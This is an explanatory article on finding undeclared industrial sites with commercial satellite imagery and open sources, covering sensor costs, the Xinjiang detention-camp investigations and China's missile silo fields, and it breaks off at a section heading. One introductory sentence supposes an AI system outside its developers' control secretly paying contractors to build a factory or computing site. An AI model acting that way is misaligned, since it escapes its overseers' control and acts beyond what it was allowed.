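# Finding undeclared industrial construction with satellite imagery and open sources

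## What commercial satellites show, and what they cost

Open-source intelligence is analysis that uses only information anyone can lawfully obtain or buy, such as satellite pictures, customs records, building permits and job adverts. The US government defines it similarly in the CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024), as intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that also meets a specific intelligence need.

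Analysts outside government use satellite imagery and open sources to look for undeclared sites, meaning facilities whose builders have not made their existence or true purpose public. A computing center that its owner has announced as a warehouse is undeclared, even if the building itself is well known. The best-known finds are the detention camps in Xinjiang, in western China, and the missile silo fields that China began building in its western deserts. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to large AI data centers.

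Human rights researchers look for undeclared sites to learn where a state is holding people, and arms control analysts look for them to count weapons that governments do not disclose. A newer use would be checking international agreements on AI, since a limit on large computing sites means little if nobody can detect a site that breaks it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one part of such checks, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already has an imagery team for nuclear safeguards. A more speculative worry is that an AI system outside its developers' control could pay contractors to build a factory or a computing site, and the workers would not need to know who the client was.

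### Sunlight, radar and heat

An optical satellite carries a digital camera that records sunlight reflected by the ground, in visible colors and in the near-infrared just beyond red. The picture looks much like an aerial photograph. The camera needs daylight, and cloud or smoke will hide the ground.

A radar satellite sends down pulses of radio waves and records the echoes, so it works equally well at night. The waves also pass through cloud because they are centimeters long or more. The sharpness of a radar image depends on the length of the antenna relative to the wavelength. NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* calculates that at a wavelength of about 5 cm, a satellite would need an antenna some 4,250 m long to tell apart objects 10 m from each other. The usual form of radar, synthetic aperture radar, simulates a long antenna by combining the echoes that a short one collects at successive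 points along the satellite's orbit. Buildings tend to show up strongly because a pulse can bounce off both ground and wall and return to the satellite. Small equipment is harder to recognize because radar images have a grainy pattern called speckle and lack natural color.

Commercial radar satellites are no longer scarce. The Finnish company ICEYE had launched 82 as of 2026, and the European Space Agency says the fleet revisits a given place on the equator every 20 hours on average. On its *Gen4* page, ICEYE advertises detail down to 16 cm for its newest model.

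Thermal sensors record infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit. They need no sunlight, though cloud blocks them, and they can help show whether a finished plant is running, which an ordinary photograph often can't. Their images have lacked detail. The thermal sensor on the American Landsat 8 and 9 satellites has pixels 100 m wide, according to Anderson, Choate and colleagues (2026), in *Landsat 8–9 Geometric and Radiometric Calibration and Characterization*, while most optical bands on the same satellites have 30 m pixels. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has 3.5 m thermal pixels. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that the satellite detected a Cuban refinery running on 25 April, two days before the government announced the plant's first products from domestic crude. SatVu chose that example itself, and the refinery's location was already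 known. SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported in December that a third satellite had begun work.

### Resolution and revisit time

Resolution and revisit time largely determine what an analyst can do with satellite images. Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Revisit time is the interval between a satellite system's successive passes over the same place.

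There is a tradeoff between resolution and coverage. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph a strip 290 km wide at 10 m resolution, or 29,000 pixels across. A camera with the same number of pixels, each covering 30 cm, would photograph a strip less than 9 km wide, and its satellite would need far more passes to cover a country. Operators have settled on roughly three compromises between resolution and coverage.

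Sentinel-2 is the coarsest of them and is free. Its two satellites together cover all land at the equator every five days, according to ESA's *Introducing Sentinel-2*. The strips they image overlap farther from the equator, and ESA's *SENTINEL-2 MISSION GUIDE* gives an interval of two to three days at middle latitudes under clear skies. The first satellite launched in June 2015 and the second in March 2017; between those dates, the interval at the equator was ten days. Only four of the camera's 13 spectral bands, three visible and one near-infrared, have 10 m pixels, according to eoPortal. The rest have 20 m or 60 m pixels.

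The American company Planet sells mid-range imagery. Its shoebox-sized Dove satellites photograph the whole land surface almost every day, and Planet delivers the pictures with 3 m pixels. The original samples are about 3.7 m apart, according to NASA, which evaluated the data for its own scientists, and resampling to a finer grid adds no detail. Planet's *Our Constellations* describes a planned successor, Owl, which would provide near-daily pictures at about 1 m.

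The sharpest commercial optical pictures have pixels of 30 to 50 cm. Vantor (formerly Maxar) and Airbus are the main sellers, and Planet has a separate fleet, SkySat, at 50 cm. These satellites photograph the places their operators point them at. A customer can order a new picture (tasking) or buy an existing one (an archive image).

To illustrate the differences, suppose a square building 200 m on a side, about the size of a large factory hall, has a round cooling fan 2 m across on its roof.

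| Pixel width | Example | The 200 m building | The 2 m fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Landsat thermal | 2 pixels across, 4 in all | 1/50 of a pixel across |
| 10 m | Sentinel-2 | 20 across, 400 in all | 1/5 of a pixel across, 3% of its area |
| 3.5 m | HotSat-2 thermal | 57 across, about 3,300 in all | just over half a pixel across |
| 3 m | Planet Dove | 67 across, about 4,400 in all | 2/3 of a pixel across |
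| 50 cm | Vantor, Airbus, SkySat | 400 across, 160,000 in all | 4 across, about 13 in all |
| 30 cm | Vantor, Airbus | 667 across, about 444,000 in all | nearly 7 across, about 35 in all |

At 10 m resolution, the building is clearly visible as a block, and an analyst can tell which month a pale roof replaced bare soil. A fan changes the brightness of one pixel by a few percent at most, so it can't be seen. At 3 m, the building's outline is sharp and large trenches or rows of equipment begin to show, but neighboring fans still blur together. To count the fans, an analyst needs several pixels per fan and some darker pixels in the gaps between them.

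Working analysts also use coarser images to find construction and finer ones to identify equipment. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of large AI data centers, describes this approach in its *Methodology*. It uses free Sentinel-2 images to spot land clearing and new buildings, and images with a resolution of 30 cm or finer to count the fans on each cooling unit. The Federation of American Scientists says that identifying a data center's equipment requires a resolution of 50 cm or finer, and that the small fans on air-cooled units generally become distinct only below 30 cm.

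One of the Federation's examples shows the gap between the tiers. A Sentinel-2 picture of a construction site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, taken on 14 October 2024, shows the outline of a perimeter with a dark brown line inside it. The line could have been almost any disturbance of the ground. A sharper Google Earth picture from a month later showed that it was the start of a paved road.

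### Why nobody buys sharp pictures of everywhere

The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial satellite imagery at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. The Chinese region of Xinjiang covers about 1.66 million square kilometers, so imaging all of it once at the lowest price would cost about $25 million. Imaging it monthly for a year would cost about $300 million.

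Current price lists support the estimate. In January 2026, LandInfo (2026), an American reseller, charged $15 for color archive images from Vantor at 50 cm. It charged more for new or sharper images and less for images from older or less popular satellites. The table uses a few list prices to calculate the cost of covering all of Xinjiang. The radar row uses the price per scene from SkyFi (2025), another reseller, and assumes that the scenes fit together without overlap.

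| Product | Price per km² | One pass over Xinjiang |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 optical, 10 m | free | free |
| ICEYE radar, 15 m, new | about $0.11 | about $0.17 million |
| SPOT optical, 1.5 m, archive | $2.50 | about $4 million |
| KOMPSAT-3 optical, 50 cm, archive | $8 | about $13 million |
| Vantor optical, 50 cm, archive | $15 | about $25 million |
| Vantor optical, 50 cm, new | $25 | about $42 million |
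| Vantor optical, 30 cm, new | $32.50 | about $54 million |

These are list prices, and a buyer on this scale would negotiate. LandInfo offers discounts on large orders, and prices vary between resellers. LandInfo sells a KOMPSAT-3 picture for $8 per square kilometer, while EOSDA charges $11 for the same picture. Other terms push the bill up. LandInfo adds 80% for new 30 cm pictures of certain high-demand regions, and a standard Vantor order allows up to 15% cloud. The archive rows assume that a suitable picture exists, but there may be none for an empty stretch of desert, and sellers sometimes withhold pictures of sensitive places.

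Besides money, searching a large region takes satellite time and analysts' time. Going by NASA's figures, a SkySat satellite can photograph about 2.3 targets a minute, each 6.6 by 10 km. At that rate, one satellite would need some 180 hours of continuous imaging to cover Xinjiang, and a satellite in low orbit is over the region for only a few minutes at a time. Someone then has to look at the images. At 10 m resolution, Xinjiang fills about 8,000 ordinary computer screens, which one person could check in 22 hours at ten seconds each. At 30 cm, it fills nearly nine million screens, which would take about twelve years of full-time work at the same pace. Software can do much of this checking, but it introduces errors of its own.

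Jeffrey Lewis, who studies nuclear proliferation at the Middlebury Institute in California, said that the "relatively small footprint of high-resolution satellite images" would have made one of the Chinese silo fields impossible to detect without frequent, wide-area pictures (quoted in Kimball, 2021, *China's Nuclear Missile Silos, Flash Floods in the Himalayas*). The arithmetic supports his claim, although the quotation comes from the website of Planet, which sells those pictures.

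Sharp pictures of a site already under suspicion are cheap. LandInfo's minimum order is 25 square kilometers, so a 50 cm Vantor picture of a suspected factory costs $375 from the archive or $625 new. Airbus's minimum for new pictures is 100 square kilometers, so a new 30 cm picture costs $3,250. A newspaper or small research group that knows where to look can afford a few dozen pictures at that price.

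### Four steps, and a way to measure delay

The prices impose an order of work on anyone searching for an undeclared site, and it has four steps.

An analyst first has to narrow the search from a whole country to an area small enough to examine, using a news report, a procurement notice, a witness, or a rule about terrain and power lines. Free and medium-resolution images can also help by showing where the ground has recently changed.

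Discovery is learning that a previously unknown site exists at a given place. Identification is working out what a discovered site is for. The Ajman site illustrates how far apart the two can be. A picture from 3 May 2024 shows fenced construction yards and some temporary white storage units, and the developer, Khazna, did not announce a data center there until October. Anyone who came across the picture in May could have reported that building work was under way. Nothing in it would have told them what the building was. (Khazna was not hiding anything, as far as the record goes; it simply had not spoken yet.)

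Confirming an identification means testing it against a different kind of evidence, such as a permit, a ground photograph, a shipping record, or an admission by the builder. A second satellite image of the same roof is weaker support because it may well contain whatever misled the analyst in the first.

Detection delay measures the success of the whole sequence. It is the time from the first ground clearing to the first correct public identification. Wrong guesses do not count as identification, and neither does what an intelligence agency knows privately. Analysts can usually work out the starting date afterwards, even for a site that nobody was watching, because Sentinel-2 and Planet have archived images of nearly everywhere for years.

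Waiting for a usable picture is normally a small part of the delay in finding a site. If a satellite passes every five days and one pass in three is free of cloud, the first clear view takes about two weeks on average, assuming the weather on each pass is independent of the last. The Federation of American Scientists says a data center usually takes 18 to 30 months to go from concept to commissioning. If a site stays unknown for much of that time, clear images of it have probably been in the archive for most of the delay, and either nobody looked at them or somebody looked and did not recognize the site.

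## How the Xinjiang detention camps were located

Satellite archives contained images of many of the Xinjiang detention camps, but analysts had no list of places to look. They got their first list from Chinese government documents.

The authorities began detaining Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other mostly Muslim minorities on a mass scale in late 2016 or early 2017. Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported the existence of camps that spring. Few outsiders could check, because police detained reporters who went to the region, and local people who talked to them risked ending up in a camp. The government at first denied that the camps existed. In February 2018, China's consul general in Kazakhstan responded to a CNN report about them by saying "we do not have such an idea in China".

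### Job adverts and construction tenders

Adrian Zenz, a German researcher who studies China's policies towards minorities, and James Leibold of La Trobe University in Melbourne began by studying adverts for police jobs. Xinjiang had advertised its public-sector jobs online since 2006, as a transparency measure. For *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State* (2017), Zenz and Leibold collected adverts from hundreds of regional websites and counted 31,687 security jobs for 2016, more than three times the 2015 figure. Their sequel, *Chen Quanguo*, appeared in China Brief in September 2017 and was named after the region's new Communist Party secretary. It reported 90,866 security jobs for the twelve months to July 2017.

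These figures count jobs offered, and fewer people were hired. In a sample of 12 recruitment rounds for assistant police in 2017, the authorities filled 63% of the posts on average. The researchers left out adverts for fewer than 50 posts and tried to remove repeats by comparing the ID numbers on the notices. About 95% of the jobs were for assistant police, mostly at small street-corner stations. The adverts therefore showed the timing and scale of a security campaign, but not the location of any camp.

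In May 2017, the city of Karamay advertised 110 posts at re-education centers. Qitai County advertised 200 assistant police jobs at its "training center". Many adverts for teachers at such centers required no degree or teaching experience but gave preference to applicants who had served in the army or police, which would be odd for a vocational school.

Construction tenders, in which officials invite companies to bid for work, had more detail. *New Evidence for China's Political Re-Education Campaign in Xinjiang* (Zenz, 2018) assembled 73 procurement and construction notices for re-education facilities, worth about 682 million yuan ($108 million). Nearly all dated from March 2017 or later. Builders needed to know what the work involved to price it, so the notices listed perimeter walls, barbed wire, reinforced doors, watchtowers and rooms for armed police. One required a surveillance system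 with "no dead angles". A typical entry in the Jamestown Foundation's *List of Government Bids Related to Re-Education Facilities* records that Payzawat County offered 25 million yuan in June 2017 for a wall, low-voltage wiring and a monitoring system at a "transformation through education" center.

An analyst can learn from a tender what a facility is for and which county it is in, but often not the exact plot of land. This narrows the search from the whole of Xinjiang to the outskirts of a few towns, and the analyst also knows roughly how large a compound to look for.

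Shawn Zhang, a student in Canada, did much of this matching in 2018 and published the results on the blogging site Medium. Al Bawaba's *Mapping China's Xinjiang Internment Camps for Uyghur and Kazakh Muslims* describes one case in which he matched the details and pictures of an air-conditioning project to a huge complex in a satellite image. The contract may still have been online because censors were unlikely to target air-conditioning work.

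The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, combined Zenz's tenders and Zhang's locations with its own searches. ASPI's *Mapping China's re-education camps*, published in November 2018, covered 28 camps with a total floor area of 2.7 million square meters. For each one, the researchers looked for evidence that it was not an ordinary prison, a drug rehabilitation center or a real vocational school. ASPI reported that the camps had grown by 465% since early 2016, but this figure may be too high. In ASPI's public database, the camp in Shufu County grew from 8,750 to 56,750 square meters, and its growth rate is listed as 649%. That is the new size as a percentage of the old one, and the actual increase was 549%. If ASPI calculated the total in the same way, the 28 camps grew by 365%.

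Matching tenders to images could locate only some of the camps. Zenz thought that his notices covered just a fraction of the construction, and Chinese censors had already taken many tenders and government web pages offline by the time ASPI published. ASPI saved its copies in the Internet Archive. Zenz's work suggested that there were around 1,200 camps, of which researchers had located a few dozen.

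### Blank squares on Baidu's map

Alison Killing, an architect, and Megha Rajagopalan, a reporter for the American outlet BuzzFeed News, met at a workshop in 2018 and decided to look for the rest of the camps. China had declined to renew Rajagopalan's visa, so they needed a method that worked from abroad.

In *Interrogating China's "Google Maps" to Investigate the Xinjiang Detention Centers*, Killing traces the idea to a *Wired* article about how Baidu, the Chinese search company, sometimes painted power station chimneys and factories out of its street-level photographs. She reasoned that Baidu might also hide camps. She looked up some camps that journalists had visited, found no street-level pictures nearby, and turned to Baidu's satellite map.

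An online satellite map is a grid of square pictures, called tiles, and the website loads a sharper set each time the user zooms in. Over one of the known camps, Baidu's map showed an old but otherwise normal picture when Killing was zoomed out. At zoom level 18, a plain light gray square covered the camp. When she zoomed in further, Baidu's ordinary street map replaced the square, showing roads and the outlines of buildings. This happened every time she zoomed out and in again.

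The plain light squares on Baidu's map did not match either a loading error or a gap in satellite coverage. When a tile failed to load, Baidu displayed a darker gray square with a watermark, and where it had no satellite picture at that level of detail, it switched to the street map.

The team then checked six camps whose locations were already public. BuzzFeed News' *Blanked-Out Spots on China's Maps Helped Us Uncover Xinjiang's Camps* (2020) reports that five had the blank squares. Someone who had visited the sixth in 2019 said it had closed, which might explain the exception. The team later found that Baidu did not use the squares in city centers, which might also explain it. A search based on the squares would therefore miss camps in converted city schools and hospitals.

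The test covered only six camps, five of which were masked by blank squares. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval for the true masking rate runs from about 36% to more than 99%. The test suggested that most camps outside city centers were masked, but it didn't measure how many blank squares covered a camp.

Christo Buschek, a programmer who had helped preserve digital evidence from the war in Syria, joined the team to help examine the tiles for all of Xinjiang. Killing had expected a few hundred thousand masked tiles, but there were about five million. They covered military bases and prisons, but also mines, power plants, solar farms and some ordinary commercial sites.

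The team narrowed the search by considering what a camp needs. Builders have to bring in heavy machinery and large amounts of material, and the police were bringing in detainees by the thousand. The compound needs electricity, water and telephone lines, which are much cheaper to extend from a nearby town than to run across a desert. Guards have families who want schools and clinics. So the team kept only the masked tiles around towns and along major roads, which left about 50,000 locations, or 1% of the total.

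Killing went through the first 10,000 locations in a week, using a web tool that Buschek had built. In a 40-hour week, that is about 14 seconds per location. At the same pace, all 50,000 would take five weeks and the full five million nearly ten years, so only the filter made the search feasible for a small team.

Nearly all the compounds the team found are close to towns, partly because the filter kept the search close to towns. The filter could have excluded a camp far from any main road even if a blank square covered it.

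### From a blank square to a camp

The team treated a blank square only as a reason to look at a place. To see what was there, they opened newer pictures of it from Google Earth, Planet and the European Space Agency's Sentinel satellites, which did not have Baidu's masks.

Killing studied satellite images of the few dozen known camps to learn what features to look for elsewhere. Where ground photographs existed, she used them to check that she was reading the images correctly. She looked for high perimeter walls, guard towers, and barbed-wire fences that divided courtyards into pens or formed corridors between buildings. A wall alone was weak evidence, because many compounds in Xinjiang have one.

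The first 10,000 locations covered all of Kashgar prefecture, in the Uyghur heartland, and part of neighboring Kizilsu. Killing learned from them where to look next. Almost every county had an old detention center in the middle of its main town and a new camp or prison on an industrial estate at the edge. When the team found nothing in a county, it kept searching there, especially if the public pictures were old.

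In some places, the sharp public satellite images were very old. The newest one of Yiwu, in the east of the region, dated from 2006 and showed the town's old prison and an empty plot on the outskirts. In such cases, the team first used medium-resolution images from Planet and Sentinel to spot a likely new compound. Planet then supplied sharp images for free, including some it took specifically for the investigation. Its 2020 image of Yiwu shows a finished prison on the plot.

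Archive images also let the team follow a compound's construction. BuzzFeed News' *Built To Last* (2020) describes a site in Shufu County that was farmland until construction began in March 2019. By August, workers had built a perimeter wall nearly 6 m high with guard towers. They then added groups of buildings up to five stories tall, and by October there were two rows of barbed wire on either side of the main compound. Work was finishing in December, when the governor of Xinjiang told reporters in Beijing that all the camps' "trainees" had graduated.

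Images taken during construction can reveal more than later ones. At some sites, the team could see the layout of the rooms because the buildings had no roofs yet. The team counted windows to work out the number of floors, and it recognized factories by their steel frames and blue metal roofs. Killing used such details to estimate that the Shufu compound had room for about 10,500 people, and that the largest complex, at Dabancheng near the regional capital, could hold more than 40,000. These are estimates of capacity, since the images cannot show how many people were inside.

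BuzzFeed News published its findings on 27 August 2020. Unless someone else had identified the Shufu compound earlier, the detection delay was about 17 months. The compound was essentially complete for the last eight of those months.

### What the 268 and the 428 include

The investigation found 268 new compounds with the features of camps or prisons. Other sources, such as procurement documents and academic research, had identified or corroborated 92 of them, and journalists had visited 19 of those 92. The other 176 were identified from satellite images alone. Guard towers were visible at 121 compounds, apparently all among the 176. The rest had heavy walls and barbed wire but no towers.

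The 92 corroborated sites do not give a success rate for the method, because some of them were among the examples from which Killing learned what a camp looks like and so would be expected to fit the description. A fair test would take compounds that the team had identified from images alone and then find out what they were. The lack of corroboration for the other 176 sites is only weak evidence against them, because few people could go and look.

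BuzzFeed News also gave a larger figure of 428 locations, which includes older and closed facilities.

| Type of location | Number |
|---|---|
| New camp or prison compounds | 268 |
| Older detention centers, not expanded in the previous four years | 47 |
| Camps that had probably closed | 39 |
| Camps that had closed | 11 |
| Prisons from before the 2016 campaign | 63 |
| Total | 428 |

The team believed that the first two groups, 315 locations in all, were in use for the detention campaign. It included the 47 older centers because former detainees said police had often held people there before moving them to camps. It left out 14 locations that other researchers had proposed, because the satellite evidence for them was weak. These figures count locations, many of which contained two or three separate facilities.

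In 2021, BuzzFeed News added 79 compounds that it and other organizations had discovered since its original count of 268, for a total of 347. It described all of them as new or as having had major construction since 2016, so some of the original compounds were probably extensions of existing sites.

### ASPI's separate count

A month after BuzzFeed's survey, ASPI published a much larger one. *Uncovering China's Muslim gulag* (2020) reports more than 380 suspected detention facilities and sorts them into four tiers by their visible security features.

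One of ASPI's best methods was to look at satellite images taken at night. The Irish Times' *Night images reveal multiple new detention sites in China's Xinjiang region* explains that the researchers looked for clusters of new lights, especially where hardly anyone lived. They then examined sharp daytime images of the same places for walls, watchtowers and internal fences. A new camp's lights stand out better in an empty desert than in a lit town, so this method may have found remote sites that the BuzzFeed team's road-and-town filter excluded from its search of Baidu's blank squares. The RAND Corporation later used night-time light to study whether the facilities on ASPI's list were still operating.

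News reports described ASPI's total as about 40% higher than earlier counts, and The China Project's *380 detention camps identified in Xinjiang, showing continued mass incarceration* (2020) compared it with BuzzFeed's 268. Part of the gap comes from different definitions. ASPI counted camps, detention centers and prisons that the authorities had built or greatly expanded since 2017, including some that had since lost their fences or closed. BuzzFeed left out 50 camps that had closed or probably closed, which would bring its total to 318. It also counted a cluster of two or three facilities as one compound, which would add to the gap if ASPI listed them separately.

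The BuzzFeed and ASPI surveys overlap too much to count as independent confirmation of each other. Both used the work of Zenz and Zhang. Nathan Ruser, who led ASPI's survey, had advised the BuzzFeed team early on, and ASPI says it drew on other researchers and journalists. Their agreement is most useful where one team found a compound through Baidu's tiles and the other found it by searching night lights.

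According to Hong Kong Free Press' *China running 380 detention centres in Xinjiang* (2020), ASPI also saw new construction at 61 or more sites between July 2019 and July 2020, while about 70 had lost fencing or perimeter walls. Both trends fit BuzzFeed's account that the authorities replaced makeshift camps in schools and hospitals with permanent high-security compounds.

### Arguments over individual buildings

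By late 2018, Chinese officials had stopped denying that the facilities existed and were calling them vocational training centers. When BuzzFeed News sent the Chinese consulate in New York a list of coordinates, the consulate said that the centers protected human rights and that the claim that a million Uyghurs were detained was a "groundless lie". BuzzFeed's article does not quote the consulate on any particular building.

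Critics later disputed the identification of particular buildings. *Netizens, local residents disprove satellite imagery-based accusations on Xinjiang* (2020), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, repeated a claim by an internet user named Chi that one of BuzzFeed's "camps", in Shule County, was a housing estate. Killing replied on Twitter that the camp was the group of buildings on the northeastern side of the complex, and that its identity "has been corroborated". Global Times then quoted unnamed residents and officials who said there was no training center there. It also complained, with some justification, that Killing had not said who had corroborated it. She and Chi could both have been right about the buildings they had in mind, since a single marker can't show where a housing estate ends and a camp begins.

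In November 2020, the Xinjiang government offered photographs of several places on ASPI's list. Global Times' *Xinjiang offers real-site photos to debunk satellite images 'evidence' of 'detention centers'* printed coordinates for two of the places, which the government said were an elementary school in Markit County and a logistics park in Bachu County. A spokesman said two others were an office building and a high school. Lew's *Australian researcher hits back at Chinese tabloid over Xinjiang report* reports that Ruser called the rebuttals "straight-up lies".

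In April 2021, the government made a much broader claim when the regional spokesman Xu Guixiang said that 343 of ASPI's 380 sites were ordinary schools, hospitals, offices, homes and shops. *China Falsely Attacks Aussie Think Tank Documenting Uyghur Persecution*, by the US government-funded broadcaster VOA, rated this false. ASPI answered that it would consider "credible feedback" and that several kinds of evidence supported its list. By then it had added 11 sites and removed six, four because they were duplicates and two because it no longer believed they were working as detention centers. ASPI found these mistakes itself, and an outside audit might have found more.

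A present-day photograph of a school is weak evidence of whether the site was once a camp, because many of the first camps were schools. Nurlan Kokteubai, an ethnic Kazakh, told BuzzFeed News that he recognized the camp where police took him in September 2017 as his daughter's old middle school. ASPI believes that the authorities turned a school in Kashgar into a large camp in 2017, then removed the signs of detention and used the site in propaganda. A dated satellite image from the period in question would be better evidence. ASPI says that even low-security camps differed from working schools in having barbed wire around individual buildings, fenced passages between them, and few cars or people in sight.

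Guan Heng, a Chinese citizen from Henan province, read the BuzzFeed report in 2020 and drove through Xinjiang that October with a rented long-range video camera to check the sites marked on its map. *Man who filmed Uyghur concentration camps now fights for his own freedom* (Lu, 2025) describes what he found at the markers, which were colored to show how confident BuzzFeed was about each site.

The gray markers, the lowest-confidence category, were the least reliable. One near the city of Hami led to a pink house that did not look like a place of detention, with no barbed wire and hardly anyone about. Two more, in Mulei County, led to a training school for farmers and herders and a vocational center. Both looked abandoned but still had barbed wire along the tops of their walls. In Hami itself, a medium-confidence marker led to a drug rehabilitation center on a busy street, which Guan doubted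 was a camp. Another led to a detention center at the end of an alley, where the neighboring yards also had high walls and barbed wire.

Other markers turned out to be official detention centers or prisons. On the edge of Urumqi, the regional capital, Guan filmed a large walled complex that did not appear on any map. Red characters on its roofs read "Reform through labor, reform through culture". He left China in 2021 and published the video that October. Chinese security officers then questioned members of his family.

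Guan's trip cannot give an error rate, because he visited too few places and chose his own route. It does suggest that BuzzFeed was right to publish its level of confidence in each site. He also noticed that every detention center has walls and watchtowers, so even from the street he could not tell whether one held Uyghurs without trial or ordinary criminal suspects. BuzzFeed had acknowledged that camps and prisons are hard to tell apart because their security features are very similar.

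Documents can distinguish the two better than images can. *A review of pre-trial detention centers in Xinjiang* (2025), published on Shahit.biz, the website of the Xinjiang Victims Database, identifies 199 past and present centers for holding criminal suspects, about a third of them retired. It relies heavily on administrative rules. In the region's 12 ordinary prefectures, each of 85 county-level units has its own center, almost always just one, with a predictable name. Researchers can therefore search for documents containing that name, and they identified a few facilities by elimination.

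In Shufu County, Shahit.biz places the pre-trial detention center about 150 m from the point that ASPI listed in 2018 as a "Legal Transformation through Education School". The two points may mark neighboring compounds or parts of the same one. Zenz had found tenders for complexes that combined re-education with criminal detention, so some sites may have been both camps and jails.

### How the censorship backfired

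The gray squares that Baidu placed over parts of its satellite map hid very little. Baidu's images of Xinjiang were mostly old and of medium resolution, so a square over a compound finished in 2019 might have covered only a picture of a field. Anyone who wanted to see the camp could open Google Earth or buy an image from Planet, neither of which Chinese censors controlled.

The masks revealed which places somebody considered sensitive. A censor who covers a site but leaves the surrounding land visible has to know where the site is, and anyone can then find it by comparing the masked map with an uncensored one. The day after BuzzFeed published, Shawn Zhang recalled in a tweet reproduced by China Digital Times that someone had suggested the government would try to blank out the camps on satellite maps. He had replied that this would leak all their locations and that the government would not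 be so stupid.

Baidu's masks were not quite that revealing, because they also covered mines, solar farms and a great deal else. Had Baidu covered only camps, the team could have read off the list in an afternoon. With five million tiles, even a filter that removed 99% of them left tens of thousands to inspect. (BuzzFeed got no answer from Baidu about the tiles, so it is unclear who chose the sites or why the squares appeared at only one zoom level.)

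Censoring documents was more effective than graying out map tiles, because a deleted tender leaves no visible gap. A researcher who has not already saved a copy may never learn that it existed.

This method would no longer work on Baidu's map. Baidu had removed the masks from known camps by the time BuzzFeed published, which let Chi argue that most of the alleged camps were plainly visible on Baidu and that nobody could confirm the map had changed. Baidu's current map can't settle that argument, but the evidence for the compounds themselves comes from other companies' images, which anyone can still check.

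A similar search could work elsewhere if a map company visibly masks individual sensitive places and another supplier sells uncensored images of the same places. A careful censor could prevent this by lowering the quality of the whole map, pasting in believable scenery, or masking thousands of empty plots as decoys. If a private builder has no influence over the map company, there will be no masks to find. The rest of the team's method doesn't depend on masking. The team used known examples to learn what a compound looks like from above, worked out where the builders would need roads and power, and then checked recent images of those places. ASPI found many of its sites by first looking for lights in the desert.

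## How repeated imaging exposed China's missile silo fields

The analysts who found China's missile silo fields in 2021 searched frequent satellite images for a kind of building site they had already seen at a missile training area in Inner Mongolia. They had no construction tenders or masked map tiles to guide them.

A silo is a vertical shaft in the ground, covered by a heavy lid, that holds a missile ready for launch. China had about 20 silos for its older, liquid-fueled intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Over six weeks in the summer of 2021, three separate groups published evidence that China was building at least 250 more.

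### The shelters at Jilantai

Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists discovered the training area, near Jilantai, in 2019. The federation's *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* follows one of its silos through a series of pictures. Workers began preparing the ground in July 2019. By early August they had dug a deep hole 6 m wide inside a shallower one 14 to 15 m wide, and the next month they put up a shed over it. They later took the shed down, and in the summer of 2021 a satellite photographed what looked like a crew loading a missile into the finished silo.

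The builders covered the first four silos at Jilantai with solid sheds and the next ten with inflatable domes like those over indoor tennis courts. *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*, from the Federation of American Scientists, noted the change before anyone found the larger fields. The domes protect the work from sandstorms, which are common there, and from winter temperatures below -25 °C, which can freeze and crack fresh concrete. They also hide the silos' details from satellites.

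But a dome makes the site much easier to find. The deep hole covers about three of Planet's 3 m pixels, while the smallest type of dome, at 4,125 square meters, covers about 460. At Sentinel-2's 10 m resolution, the dome still fills about 41 pixels, while the hole fills less than a third of one.

A single image of a dome shows little about what is inside. Workers usually clear the ground, put up the dome, dig and build under it for several months, and then take it down to finish the surface works in the open. At some sites they start digging first, so the hole is briefly visible before the dome goes up. An analyst with images from many dates can see that hole, and later the silo lid once the dome is gone.

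### Eveleth's search

Decker Eveleth had been a fellow at the Middlebury Institute's James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and was about to start a master's degree at the institute. He had already worked with Jeffrey Lewis and David La Boon on a map of China's missile brigades. There was some reason to expect more silos, because the US Defense Department had written in three successive annual reports that China appeared to be considering them for its new DF-41 missile. In an article by Cipriani for Middlebury's website, Lewis credits Eveleth with "a clever search strategy" and says they had both thought more silos might exist, but far fewer than Eveleth found.

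Terrain limits the area that analysts have to search. A large silo field needs a wide stretch of open, fairly level ground where bedrock is deep enough to allow digging, and a way to bring in heavy parts. The deserts of northern China have plenty of such ground. They are also beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Tearline's *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields*, written after the discoveries, set out to turn these site requirements into measurable criteria for bedrock depth, slope, land cover and distance to a railway. Its values came from the three known fields, so testing them would require a fourth.

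In the desert near Yumen, Gansu province, Eveleth found rows of shelters matching the ones at Jilantai. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) counts 120 construction sites, each about 3 km from its nearest neighbors. The Washington Post reported the discovery on 30 June 2021 and gave the count as 119.

The sites form an almost perfect triangular grid, so an analyst who finds a few domes in a row knows where to look for the next one. Each silo has about 7.8 square kilometers to itself, so 120 silos need roughly 940 square kilometers. Kristensen and colleagues put the whole field at about 1,110 square kilometers. Lewis and Eveleth put it at about 1,800, perhaps because they drew a wider boundary.

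A high-resolution commercial satellite image covers only about 78 square kilometers, enough for ten silos in the grid, so photographing the area that Lewis and Eveleth described would take at least 24 images. Planet's Dove satellites had already been photographing the whole area, so Eveleth could search their images first. The team then asked Planet to aim its SkySat satellites at the sites.

The team used the same archive to date the construction but misread it at first. Lewis and Eveleth told journalists that work had begun after February 2021. When they checked older images more closely, they found earlier work they had missed, dating from March 2020. This correction lengthened the estimated detection delay from about four months to about fifteen.

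They were still right about the pace, because most of the construction came after February 2021. The builders put up only 11 shelters between March and October 2020. If they started the other 109 sites between February and June 2021, they averaged more than 20 a month.

Those first 11 shelters were solid sheds, like the first four at Jilantai. Kristensen had found Jilantai in 2019, so an analyst who remembered his pictures might have recognized the sheds in the Yumen desert in late 2020. But 11 sheds are much easier to overlook than a hundred white domes, and nobody had a particular reason to look there.

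### Two more fields in six weeks

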